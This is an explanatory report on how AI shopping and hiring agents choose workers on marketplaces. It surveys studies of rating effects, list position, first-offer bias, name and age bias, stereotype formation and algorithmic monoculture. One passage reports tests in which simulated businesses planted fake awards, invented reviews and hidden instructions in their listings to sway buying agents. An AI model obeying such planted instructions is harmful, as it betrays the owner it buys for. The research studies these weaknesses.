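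When Cherep and colleagues widened the gaps between ratings, the effect hardly grew, which suggests that the models respond more to which rating is higher than to how much higher it is. But a model first has to detect the difference. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the best-rated of eight otherwise identical products 29% of the time when the gap was a tenth of a star, but only 5% of the time when ratings ranged from 3.0 to 4.5. In some failures the model treated the products as identical, and in others it named the best one but chose another.

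A short instruction from the user can override all of this. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user "doesn't put much stock in what other customers think", price became the main influence. Telling the models that the user valued highly rated products had the opposite effect. Which courier gets hired therefore depends partly on an instruction that neither courier will see.

### Claims written by the seller

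What workers write about themselves can influence an agent's choice alongside their ratings. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the monetary value of similar claims about products. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, to choose between two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, star rating and number of ratings. They added a sentence to one description, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers", and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time.

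Six of the claims and wordings were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price, although they looked equally strong at equal prices, where each won at least 95% of the choices. On a $40 delivery, one unproven sentence could justify a courier asking for 64 cents to $8.56 more.

In Chu and Hou's study, a description that cited invented clinical evidence helped a brand as much as about 0.17 extra stars, nearly the whole gap between the two couriers. With that description, an invented brand beat the known brand in 55% of trials with Claude Sonnet, 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Gemini 3 Flash. More aggressive claims worked even better on GPT-4o-mini, but with Claude Sonnet the rate fell to 9%. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the models again recommended the known brand 94% of the time.

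Bansal and colleagues tested similar tricks with simulated service businesses, some of which added fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of them, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most. GPT-4o and two small open models paid a business more often when it claimed false credentials or popularity.

The difference between the two studies probably has as much to do with the task as with the models. Customers in the restaurant market wanted particular dishes and amenities, and the agents could check whether a business had them. The models in the skincare study saw only identical listings. Hiring a courier can resemble either case, because the agent has facts to check when the owner needs a van and a driver with a cold box, but few when the owner just wants a parcel moved.

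### The first offer

Bansal and colleagues found the largest bias when agents chose among proposals. Agents accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never. Even the model that compared most, GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. The study shows that an agent may stop comparing once it has an acceptable offer. It doesn't show whether a better rating would have made an agent wait, because the simulated businesses had no star ratings.

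Under RentAPerson's instructions, an agent is supposed to accept a high-confidence applicant immediately, and applications arrive one at a time without ratings. If a courier rated 4.7 applies two minutes before one rated 4.9, the agent may hire the first without learning that the second exists. The higher rating, which would nearly decide a side-by-side comparison, then has no effect, and workers who respond quickly have the advantage.

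*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market in which 50 agents, running on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, each choose a carrier every day. They choose from a list that shows prices, capacity, specialties, average ratings and the number of rated shipments. In one version of the market, 34 to 38 of the 50 GPT agents made the same carrier their first choice on the first day, and the Claude and Gemini agents also favoured it most often. It was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability.

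Human customers spread their hires among workers partly because they disagree about what matters. AI buyers that compare the same few details about each courier may agree far more, so a small advantage can win one courier most of a day's jobs. Giving agents different instructions did create some variety. By the end of the month in one run, agents told to put reliability first were choosing carriers with an average reliability of 0.88 out of 1, while those told to save money were choosing carriers that averaged 0.45.

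Agents don't always use a record well, however. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, AI customers rarely punished dishonest experts. In one version of the market, adding reputation led experts that aimed for overall efficiency to undertreat and overcharge less, but to sell customers more treatment than they needed.

### When the options are people

The experiments above varied ratings, but their agents chose goods or businesses. Experiments in which models select people mostly use résumés without ratings, so they show what else influences the choice.

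Researchers usually test for prejudice by changing only the name on an application. They need many names, because any one name may suggest more than race or gender. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used real job descriptions and anonymous résumés based on real ones, to which they added 80 names that signalled Black men, Black women, white men or white women.

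*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a paired test of this kind on 14 models, with more than 24,000 job postings for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. Field experiments on human employers have found a racial gap in the same direction. OpenAI's 2024 models favoured candidates with Black names by 0.6 points, and its 2026 models had no racial gap. On gender, all the models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or had no gap.

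These averages can hide differences within a group, such as the lower scores for Black men that An, Huang and colleagues found. A null result for one company's models also doesn't show that the other models an agent might run on are unbiased. But the largest gap in the 14-model test is smaller than the 4 to 7 points that a difference of 0.07 stars would produce under Allouah and colleagues' weights. The two figures come from different decisions, but they suggest that a marketplace that checks only for bias based on names may overlook a larger effect from its own ratings.

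The hiring studies described earlier found that models also favour applications written by certain AI models, often their own. The bias is weaker when the model judging them can also read a CV. An agent on RentAPerson starts with only an excerpt of the cover letter, so the bias could be strong there.

The way an agent screens applications also affects how many advance. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared two screening methods on 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the usual method, the model reads the résumé once and decides. In the other, an agent representing the employer and an agent representing the candidate exchange evidence before the decision. The second method raised the share of applications that advanced from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Claude Opus 4.7.

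The effect was much larger for the 191 borderline applications. Over three runs, their pass rate rose from 4.5% to 26.2% with GPT-5.5 and from 6.5% to 16.1% with Claude Opus 4.7. The exchange also led to the rejection of some applications that the single reading had advanced, so it did more than relax the standard. A courier with a 4.7 average is often a similar borderline case. An agent that asks about the courier's one bad rating, instead of only comparing scores, might learn that the building's lift had broken.

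### What an operator can control

Operators decide which fields an agent sees, and removing one makes the agent rely more on another. When Cherep and colleagues gave both products the same rating, the models relied more on price. GPT-4.1's preference for the cheaper product grew from 32 to 62 percentage points, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 30 to 93. A marketplace that hides small differences in ratings could therefore keep the courier rated 4.7 from losing work to the one rated 4.9 because of a single complaint, but it could also push both to undercut each other.

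Rounding needs the same care because it can hide or exaggerate a difference in ratings. The two couriers' ratings differ by 0.2, but both become 5 when rounded to whole stars. Rounding to half stars instead gives them 4.5 and 5, which widens the gap to 0.5.

Platform badges strongly affect an agent's choice. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly. An operator that labels someone a top courier should expect the label to affect the choice about as much as an extra 0.1 to 0.35 stars, and should be able to justify how it awards the label.

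The wording of a record matters too. Among the sentences that Buecheler and colleagues tested, the choice between "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" had one of the largest effects on price, although both describe the same record. A site should therefore present every worker's record in the same form and keep it separate from text that the worker wrote. Ezaki and colleagues found that displaying each carrier's remaining capacity for the day cut the share of requests going to the three most popular carriers from 46% to 29% and more than doubled the buyers' gains. A list of couriers could likewise show how many jobs each can still take that day.

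The effect of list order is harder to neutralise. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row of Allouah and colleagues' shop had about the same effect as an extra quarter of a star, enough for a product rated 4.7 there to beat one rated 4.9 below it. The models kept such preferences when they received a plain data list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so an operator can't rely on a fixed order staying fair. Shuffling the list for every search stops the same worker from always benefiting, although the agent can still favour a position.

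Ezaki and colleagues found no clear difference in concentration between fixed and shuffled lists, but they ran the fixed list only five times and could have missed a modest one. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that showing applications together would help more. The same leading models that accepted the first proposal showed almost no preference among three identical businesses listed together in a search result. A marketplace could collect applications for an hour and deliver them in one shuffled message, with the ratings included. That should reduce the advantage of applying quickly, although urgent errands can't wait an hour.

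The number of ratings should appear beside the average, because models use it. In the shopping experiments, a longer record made up for a lower score, and a courier averaging 4.7 from 200 ratings would beat one averaging 4.9 from ten under all three sets of weights. None of these experiments compared lists with and without the number, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

An operator can also build the number of ratings into the score. Chiu and colleagues' market pulls each reputation towards the average for its type of task, and pulls hardest on short records. In a simplified version with stars, the site adds 20 imaginary ratings at the site's average, say 4.5, to everyone's record. The courier with ten ratings then falls from 4.9 to 4.63, and one with 50 ratings falls from 4.7 to 4.64. The courier with 50 ratings now ranks slightly higher, whereas the three shopping models, given the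 raw averages and counts, would still pick the 4.9 courier 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the other.

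## Whether choosing by ratings locks people out

Imaginary ratings keep buyers from overrating lucky beginners, but they also give a courier with no record exactly the site's average score, so the courier ranks below every established courier who scores even slightly higher. Newcomers need ratings to climb, but only buyers who hire them can rate them, and buyers who choose by ratings hire someone else. Economists have worked out, mostly for human buyers, when this loop shuts people out permanently. The evidence on language models comes from hiring games and résumé tests, not from the new marketplaces.

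### The loop between being hired and being rated

Suppose an AI buyer needs many deliveries, one at a time, and two couriers charge the same price. One has done 100 jobs, 80 of them successfully. The other is new and would succeed on 90 jobs in 100, but nobody knows that.

The buyer has to assume something about a courier it knows nothing about. A common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first job. With this prior, the estimate after s successes in n jobs is

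(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The established courier's estimate is 81/102, or 0.79, and the newcomer's is 1/2, or 0.50. Greedy selection, which always hires the worker with the highest current estimate, picks the established courier. The newcomer's estimate stays at 0.50 because the newcomer never works. The established courier would have to fail 60 times in a row before the two estimates became equal. In every 100 jobs, the buyer gets about ten more failed deliveries than the newcomer would have caused, and it cannot detect the mistake from its own data.

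Thompson sampling is a rule that explores, meaning that it sometimes hires a less proven worker in order to learn how good they are. For each courier it draws one plausible success rate at random, with rates that fit the record better coming up more often, and it hires the courier with the higher draw. The established courier's draws mostly fall between 0.71 and 0.87. The newcomer's can fall anywhere, and they come out higher 21% of the time, so the newcomer gets about one job in five. The table shows how that share changes with the newcomer's first results, if the established courier's record stays as it is:

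| Newcomer's record | Estimated success rate | Does greedy selection hire the newcomer? | Chance that Thompson sampling does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.50 | No | 21% |
| One failure | 0.33 | No | 4% |
| One success | 0.67 | No | 37% |
| Two successes | 0.75 | No | 50% |
| Three successes | 0.80 | Yes | 60% |

Three good deliveries would lead even a greedy buyer to choose the courier, and a courier this good has a 73% chance of making them. Bad luck on the first job hurts the courier under either rule, but a buyer that uses Thompson sampling will eventually try the courier again.

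The uniform prior underrates newcomers on sites where most couriers are good. If newcomers there succeed 75% of the time on average, a sensible buyer starts from an estimate of 0.75. That is below 0.79, so a greedy buyer still never hires the newcomer.

Exploring also brings the buyer more failures, about three more under the uniform prior when ten trial jobs go to a newcomer instead of the established courier. Most newcomers turn out worse than the courier, and switching to the few who turn out better gains about 0.02 successes per job, averaged over all newcomers. Even if ten trials revealed a newcomer's ability exactly, the buyer would need roughly 140 further jobs to make up for the extra failures. An owner who wants one parcel collected should therefore hire the established courier, although later buyers would benefit from the information a trial provides.

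The loop is somewhat weaker in real marketplaces. A courier can make only so many deliveries a day, so other people get work when the best-known couriers are busy. This helps little where jobs are scarce. Newcomers who apply quickly also benefit when agents take the first adequate offer.

A newcomer can also charge less, but the discount may have to be very large. If a successful delivery is worth $100 to an owner who pays the courier whether or not it succeeds, an established courier charging $40 has an expected value of about $39.40 after pay. The newcomer would have to charge about $10.60 to match that.

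### How a small bias becomes permanent

Clara and Dev are equally good couriers with 100 ratings each. Ten of Clara's customers gave four stars and the rest gave five, so her average is 4.9. Dev's ratings are the same, except that ten more customers gave him four stars instead of five out of prejudice, so his average is 4.8.

An agent that sorts workers by average rating and hires the top result gives every later job to Clara. The ten prejudiced customers lowered Dev's average by a tenth of a star, and under this rule that is enough for him to lose his income. He also gets no new ratings, so his average would still be 4.8 a year later even if those ten customers left the site the next day.

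A less rigid agent does less damage. If it used the weights that Allouah and colleagues estimated for shopping models, it would give Dev between 30% and 38% of the jobs. But Clara would collect ratings faster, and the same models favour longer records, so her advantage would slowly grow.

Thompson sampling wouldn't solve Dev's problem either. It would give him more jobs at first, but if one customer in ten remained prejudiced, the new ratings would only make the estimate of 4.8 more precise. Exploration can correct an estimate based on too little data, but not one based on unfair ratings. To protect Dev, a marketplace has to change how people rate him, for example by using a simpler scale, as well as how agents choose workers.

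### When an early disadvantage grows and when it fades

Employers can exclude a group without being prejudiced against it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a market in which many unprejudiced firms hire one after another, each wanting only the best worker for its own vacancy. The firms learn from shared records of past hires how workers' visible characteristics relate to skill. A minority group has fewer records, so estimates of its members' skill are more likely to be far off.

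A small example shows why such an error can last. Suppose workers from both groups succeed 80% of the time, and firms have records of 100 majority workers and five minority workers. There is a 26% chance that at most three of the five minority workers succeeded, making their group's success rate look like 60% or lower. An error that large is practically impossible with 100 records. Firms that see the low figure hire from the majority, so they collect no new minority records that could correct it. If all five had succeeded, firms would have hired more minority workers, and the new records would have corrected the overestimate by bringing it down towards 80%.

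Komiyama and Noda show that when the groups are equally able, this lasting underestimation is inefficient as well as unfair. The firms' total loss grows in proportion to the number of hires because they never correct their mistake. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the field, two remedies work in the model, subsidising exploration and temporarily applying a Rooney rule, which makes every firm interview at least one minority candidate as a finalist.

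The survey also covers work by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, who find that a small early disadvantage can grow or correct itself, depending on whether a job mainly reveals failures or successes. Suppose buyers think Clara has a 51% chance of being a reliable courier and Dev a 50% chance, and they always hire whoever looks better. Reliable couriers never fail, and unreliable ones fail one job in ten. Clara gets the first job. After ten deliveries without a failure, buyers put her chance of being reliable at 75%, while Dev's is still 50%. He gets work only if she fails, and there is a 51% chance she never will.

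Now suppose Clara and Dev are both designers. Good designers produce something outstanding in one job out of ten, and ordinary designers never do. After one ordinary result, Clara's chance of being good falls from 51% to 48%, so she loses her head start and Dev gets the next job.

This suggests that couriers are at greater risk of lasting exclusion than designers or photographers. Reputation inflation could spread that risk to design work, though, because once almost every job gets five stars, only a bad rating gives buyers new information, as is already the case in delivery.

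Ratings can also favour one group over another through their accuracy. Che, Kim and Zhong (2020), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, an early draft, study a market with two equally able groups of workers. Each worker has a good or a bad rating, and each worker's ability changes from time to time, so ratings go out of date until somebody hires the worker and corrects them. Among workers with a good rating, the share who really are good is

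μ = 1 − δ / (2δ + αψ)

where δ is how often ability changes, α is the chance that a job corrects a wrong rating, and ψ is how often buyers hire such workers. Take δ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. If buyers hire well-rated members of one group at a rate of 2 and those of the other at a rate of 1, the shares are 86% and 78%. Buyers then have a rational reason to prefer the group they already hire more often, because its good ratings are more trustworthy. Their preference keeps those ratings accurate, which justifies the preference.

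The same process doesn't harm workers with bad ratings. If buyers start hiring more of the badly rated workers from one group, they learn faster which of them deserve the rating. With the same numbers, the share of good workers among them drops from 22% to 14%, so buyers become less inclined to hire them and the two groups end up level. In this model, discrimination falls on the successful members of the neglected group.

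Equal treatment is always possible in the market that Che and colleagues describe, but it can be unstable, so that a small shift of attention towards one group tips the market into discrimination. This happens only when finding and hiring a worker is easy and the number of buyers is moderate. Knowing a worker's group adds little when there are very few buyers, because neither group's ratings mean much, or when there are very many, because both groups' ratings are accurate.

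AI buyers make searching and hiring easier, so they could move a market into the dangerous range. But the model assumes that buyers see only a worker's current rating and that all workers charge the same price. If a marketplace shows how many ratings a worker has and how recent they are, a buyer can judge how trustworthy the average is without considering the worker's group. A buyer who knows something about an individual worker also has less need to guess from the group, and Che and colleagues cite field evidence that ratings reduce discrimination in some settings.

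### Language models and four invented villages

These models assume that buyers learn from the results of earlier hires. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models learn in that position, using a game adapted from psychology. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had earlier shown, in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, that people can come to believe identical groups differ because they explore too little.

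In the game, the model is a hiring consultant for the mayor of an invented town, Toma City, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The town's 20 occupations are grouped into four kinds by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Lawyers and bankers are one kind, and janitors and cashiers another. In each of 40 rounds, the model sees one vacancy and four new applicants, one from each village, and is told only which village each comes from. It picks one, learns whether that person suited the job, and earns a point if so. In the main version, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

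The first version of the study covered 16 models: three generations of Google's Gemini Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet, five of Meta's Llama models, two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and DeepSeek-R1. Most played the game both by answering directly and by writing out their reasoning before each choice.

Wu and colleagues measured the results with three indices. A stratification index rises when each village ends up in its own kind of job. A divergence index compares the mix of jobs that different villages get. A third index measures how much a village's jobs change from one run of the game to the next. A high value means the stereotypes are arbitrary, because the same model sends the Tufa to law firms in one run and to kitchens in another.

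The researchers also checked that the models had no initial preference among the villages. They asked five models for 400 separate first picks with each way of answering, giving them no earlier results to learn from. The stratification index stayed between 0.03 and 0.23, well below the level that random hiring produces in the game.

Over 40 rounds, however, the models sorted the villages into different kinds of work, and their allocations were less fair than those of human participants. Newer and larger models did worse. The published version covers 15 models, of which o3 segregated the applicants most severely, according to the news report *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026).

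Wu and colleagues think that stronger models do worse because they learn more precisely from past results. A simple calculation supports this for an agent that tallies each village's successes in each kind of job and always hires from the village with the highest estimated success rate. If every village succeeds 90% of the time, the first village the agent tries has an 80% chance of getting every later job of that kind. The agent still scores well because all the villages are good, so it has no incentive to spread the jobs. A weaker model that picks more erratically spreads them more fairly by accident.

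The researchers then tried to reduce the sorting:

| Change to the game | Effect on sorting by group |
|---|---|
| Success rate of 10% in every job | GPT-4o came close to random hiring |
| Success rates that GPT-4o itself considered realistic, from 6% to 87% | GPT-4o's index rose again, to 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first |
| Applicants' age, education, or both | Index fell on average by 0.43, 0.59 and 0.70 |
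| Applicants' hair colour, tattoo shape, or both | Index fell on average by 0.25, 0.44 and 0.42 |
| Requests to be fair, or mentions of values such as equality | Sometimes helped, but much less than the bonus |
| Bonus points for hiring from a less-used village | Almost all models fell below both random hiring and humans; Gemini stayed biased |

A low success rate helps because the first hire usually fails, so the model tries another village. Nobody can make real jobs that hard, and GPT-4o went back to sorting under realistic success rates, which suggests that the problem would persist in practice.

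Wu and colleagues tested the personal details in a different game, in which models assigned refugees from four small ethnic groups to cities. Age and education gave the models explanations other than ethnicity for why a placement had succeeded. But the index measured only sorting by ethnic group, so some models may have begun to sort people by education without the index showing it.

The bonus worked best because it rewarded exploration directly. Hiring the first person from a village for a given kind of job earned an extra point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. But when Wu and colleagues secretly made each village better at one kind of job, the same bonus lowered the number of successful hires. So an operator would have to know whether the groups differ before using the bonus.

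The applicants in Toma City had no individual records, so the experiment shows how models treat strangers, not how they weigh one courier's 4.7 rating against another's 4.9. An agent also needs a memory to form a stereotype, so one that hires a single courier and keeps no notes can't form one. But an owner who saves the outcome of every errand for the agent to read next time recreates the conditions of the experiment, with couriers' names and neighbourhoods in place of the villages. A couple of lucky deliveries from one district might then be enough to direct the next month's work to couriers there.

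### One judgement repeated by many buyers

A greedy or prejudiced buyer does limited harm if other buyers judge workers differently. The harm grows when many buyers use the same algorithm, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms judged independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, and it always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none.

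Buying from different AI companies therefore gives less variety than it seems to. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern holds, AI buyers will judge workers more similarly as the models improve.

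Two studies of forecasting, both outside hiring, show how little extra opinion a crowd of models can add. If N judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, so the three together would be worth about 1.2. Some of that agreement may come from questions whose answers were in the models' training data. Still, ten reviews from agents on one model may be worth little more than one.

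In the market that Kim and colleagues simulated, 75% of applicants would get no interview even if every firm judged perfectly, because all the firms would want the same people. An exclusion rate therefore has to be split into the part that comes from agreement about merit and the part that comes from shared error.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from different companies before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. Random choices would exclude about 1% of applicants. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training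 and 17.3% after it.

Most of the increase came from greater agreement about skills, degrees and job history, which post-trained models weighed more heavily. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. The profiles were short summaries, so the exact rates may not hold for full résumés. The results still suggest that a market can choose better workers on average while shutting out more older people.

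The largest body of field evidence predates the use of language models in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks, and algorithms from a single company, pymetrics, used the results to decide whether to recommend them. Employers usually rejected anyone without a recommendation. Across all jobs, 41.8% of applications received no recommendation.

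At that average rate, independent decisions would leave about 3% of people who applied to four jobs with no recommendation, and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. The researchers made their own comparison using each job's rejection rate, and also found far more people with no recommendation than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment, however, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce.

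Some of the excess at pymetrics could arise because people who succeed early stop applying, which leaves many weak candidates among those who reach ten applications. Bommasani and colleagues partly avoided this problem by taking 939 random applicants and running their game results through 495 of the company's models. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. But applicants to a realistic range of jobs needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had judged independently.

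Pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect all of that person's applications to its clients during that time. An unfair star rating can likewise keep affecting a worker's chances of being hired.

Across all the company's jobs, the recommendation rates for Black and Asian applicants were within the range that American regulators normally accept. But Bommasani and colleagues found that the algorithms for 10.6% of jobs recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that the researchers don't yet know the cause. A marketplace that compares hiring rates only across the whole site could miss that couriers are being excluded from particular kinds of work.

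Researchers disagree about how much damage monoculture does. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Once one firm has hired the top candidate on a shared list, the next firm chooses from the same list, with no independent judgement to correct its mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made algorithms more likely to give bad outcomes to the same people, but the results were mixed when the algorithms shared only an underlying model.

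*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, proves a limit on the total loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there isn't grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that monoculture makes systemic exclusion more likely. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that shared algorithms can help applicants on average, because about as many people find jobs either way and those with several offers can choose between them.

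Much of this disagreement is about what to count. If a site has 100 jobs and 3,000 applicants, 2,900 people miss out whether or not the buyers agree on whom to hire. Total welfare may hardly change, but if the buyers all choose the same way, the same people miss out every time, rather than different people each day. Lasting exclusion causes harms that a single day's total doesn't include, since long unemployment drains savings, damages health and leads some people to stop looking for work.

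On a marketplace, this can happen even if the buyers' agents run different models and come from different companies, as long as they read the same score. Suppose a courier has ten five-star ratings and then gets an unfair one-star rating, which lowers the average to 4.64. Nine more five-star ratings would bring it back to 4.8. But if every buyer requires at least 4.8, the courier will never get the jobs needed to earn them. If one buyer in five ignored the average, or read the comment behind the one-star rating, the courier could earn the nine ratings from those buyers and qualify with the other buyers again.

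## Ways to give workers without a record a chance

Marketplace operators call a worker's lack of ratings the cold start problem. Researchers and platforms have tested several remedies on human employers and shoppers, or on software that screens applicants for human recruiters, but no published test covers an AI buyer.

### Hiring newcomers at random

The simplest remedy is to hire newcomers and publish how they did. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013) describes a 2010 experiment that did this on oDesk, a marketplace for remote work. Pallais offered a ten-hour job copying census records into a spreadsheet, and 3,767 data-entry workers applied at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 at random and used the other 2,815 as a comparison group. About three-quarters of those hired had never had a job on the site.

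She rated each worker from 1 to 5 on measured speed, accuracy and punctuality, and gave her ratings the same spread as the market's. Half of the workers could receive only a stock comment ("It was a pleasure working with" and the name). In the other half, anyone rated 4 or higher also got a factual comment on their speed and accuracy, and on whether they met the deadline and followed instructions. The table shows the workers' outcomes over the next two months, excluding her own job.

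| | Not hired by Pallais | Hired, stock comment | Hired, factual comment if rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier jobs: found work | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| No earlier jobs: average earnings | $10 | $27 | $30 |
| Earlier jobs: found work | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Earlier jobs: average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

Newcomers benefited from having any rating, while workers who already had a record benefited only from the added information. Across both groups, the average gain in earnings grew from about $20 after two months to $66 after six, compared with the $16.64 per worker that Pallais had spent.

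The workers gained from what employers learned about them rather than from practice. The average worker spent only 7.6 hours on the task. While the workers were doing it, other employers could see that somebody had hired them but not how well they were doing, and the workers found no more jobs than the comparison group. The extra jobs came in the week after their ratings appeared.

Factual comments can also lower a worker's earnings. Among workers rated 4 or 5, a comment revealing a missed deadline cut earnings over the next two months by about $35, while one confirming a met deadline raised them by $24. Many trial jobs also failed. Of the workers hired, 18% never returned the file or logged any hours, and 30% of those who did return data had more than a third of the cells wrong.

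Pallais tested whether the newcomers took work from others by comparing oDesk's 74 job categories, some of which received many of her newly rated workers and some almost none. Employment grew more in the affected categories, by about 950 hours a week in total. Her workers' hours rose by about 1,010 a week, so they took little work from others. However, average pay in the affected categories fell by an estimated 22 cents an hour. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it depends on the assumption that the categories would otherwise have followed their earlier trends.

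Her central estimate of benefits and costs covers six months:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra earnings for workers | $52,000 |
| Extra profit for employers | $2,800 |
| Value of workers' time in the extra jobs | −$24,700 |
| What employers gave up to offer the extra jobs | −$1,400 |
| Value of workers' time in Pallais's own job | −$7,200 |
| Pallais's time managing them | −$800 |
| Net benefit | $20,700 |

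Less favorable assumptions reduce the net benefit to $2,700, and more favorable ones raise it to $37,700. The estimate excludes the wages she paid because they were a transfer from her to the workers. Unlike the spreadsheets, which were worthless to her, a real errand would have some value, but a botched one can also do more harm than a bad spreadsheet. The figures also leave out employers and workers outside oDesk.

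### Why no single buyer pays for the trial

Pallais spent about $15,800 on wages and got nothing back. Workers received about 95% of the gains in the first two rows of the table. Even if all of oDesk's employers had split this cost, their extra profit would have covered less than a fifth of it.

Suppose that trying a newcomer costs a buyer $10 in expected failures. One newcomer in five is so good that each of their next 40 jobs is worth $5 more to whoever hires them. The average trial produces $40 of value (a fifth of $200), so a buyer with all 40 jobs to offer would gladly run it. If 40 buyers have one job each, the buyer who runs the trial pays $10 and the others read the rating for free. Once the rating is public, the worker can also charge $5 more, which leaves the buyers with none of the gain.

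Newcomers gain the most from a trial job, but they can pay for only so much of it by accepting lower wages. On oDesk, their wage couldn't go below zero, and Pallais argues that workers have no practical way to promise an employer cheap work later. More than half of oDesk's employers only ever offered one job, so many would not have benefited from such a promise.

An AI company whose agents hire for thousands of owners could recover more of the cost of trying out newcomers by sharing the results among its agents. But it would then have a reason to keep those results off the public record, and only that company would know which newcomers had done well.

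### A screening algorithm with an exploration bonus

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested exploration on 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants from the application alone, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

The researchers trained two algorithms on the people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then let each choose whom to interview from 2018 to April 2019. The first, which represents ordinary hiring software, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of getting hired. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

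score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

The algorithm's uncertainty is larger for applicants who differ from the people in its training data. Suppose it gives one applicant a 12% chance with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another a 10% chance with an uncertainty of 5. Adding 1.96 times the uncertainty to each estimate gives scores of 15.9 and 19.8, so the second applicant gets the interview. Thompson sampling has a similar effect because it draws each applicant's score at random from the distribution of likely values.

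| | Human recruiters | Trained on past hires | With exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired after interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Many people the algorithms chose never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes for the last row in three ways.

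They first looked only at applicants who were interviewed. When the ordinary algorithm and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed, 17% to 20% of the applicants the algorithm preferred were hired, compared with 5% to 8% of those the recruiter model preferred. This comparison can't show whether recruiters were good at rejecting the worst applicants before the interview stage.

The second method, which produced the figures in the table, lets each interviewed person stand in for similar people who were passed over. Suppose an algorithm picks 40 applicants of a kind that recruiters interview one time in ten. Four of them had interviews and one got the job. Each of the four counts as ten people, so the one hire counts as ten and the estimate is ten hires out of 40. The method fails if recruiters knew something that isn't in the data, but these recruiters never met applicants and worked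 from the same forms.

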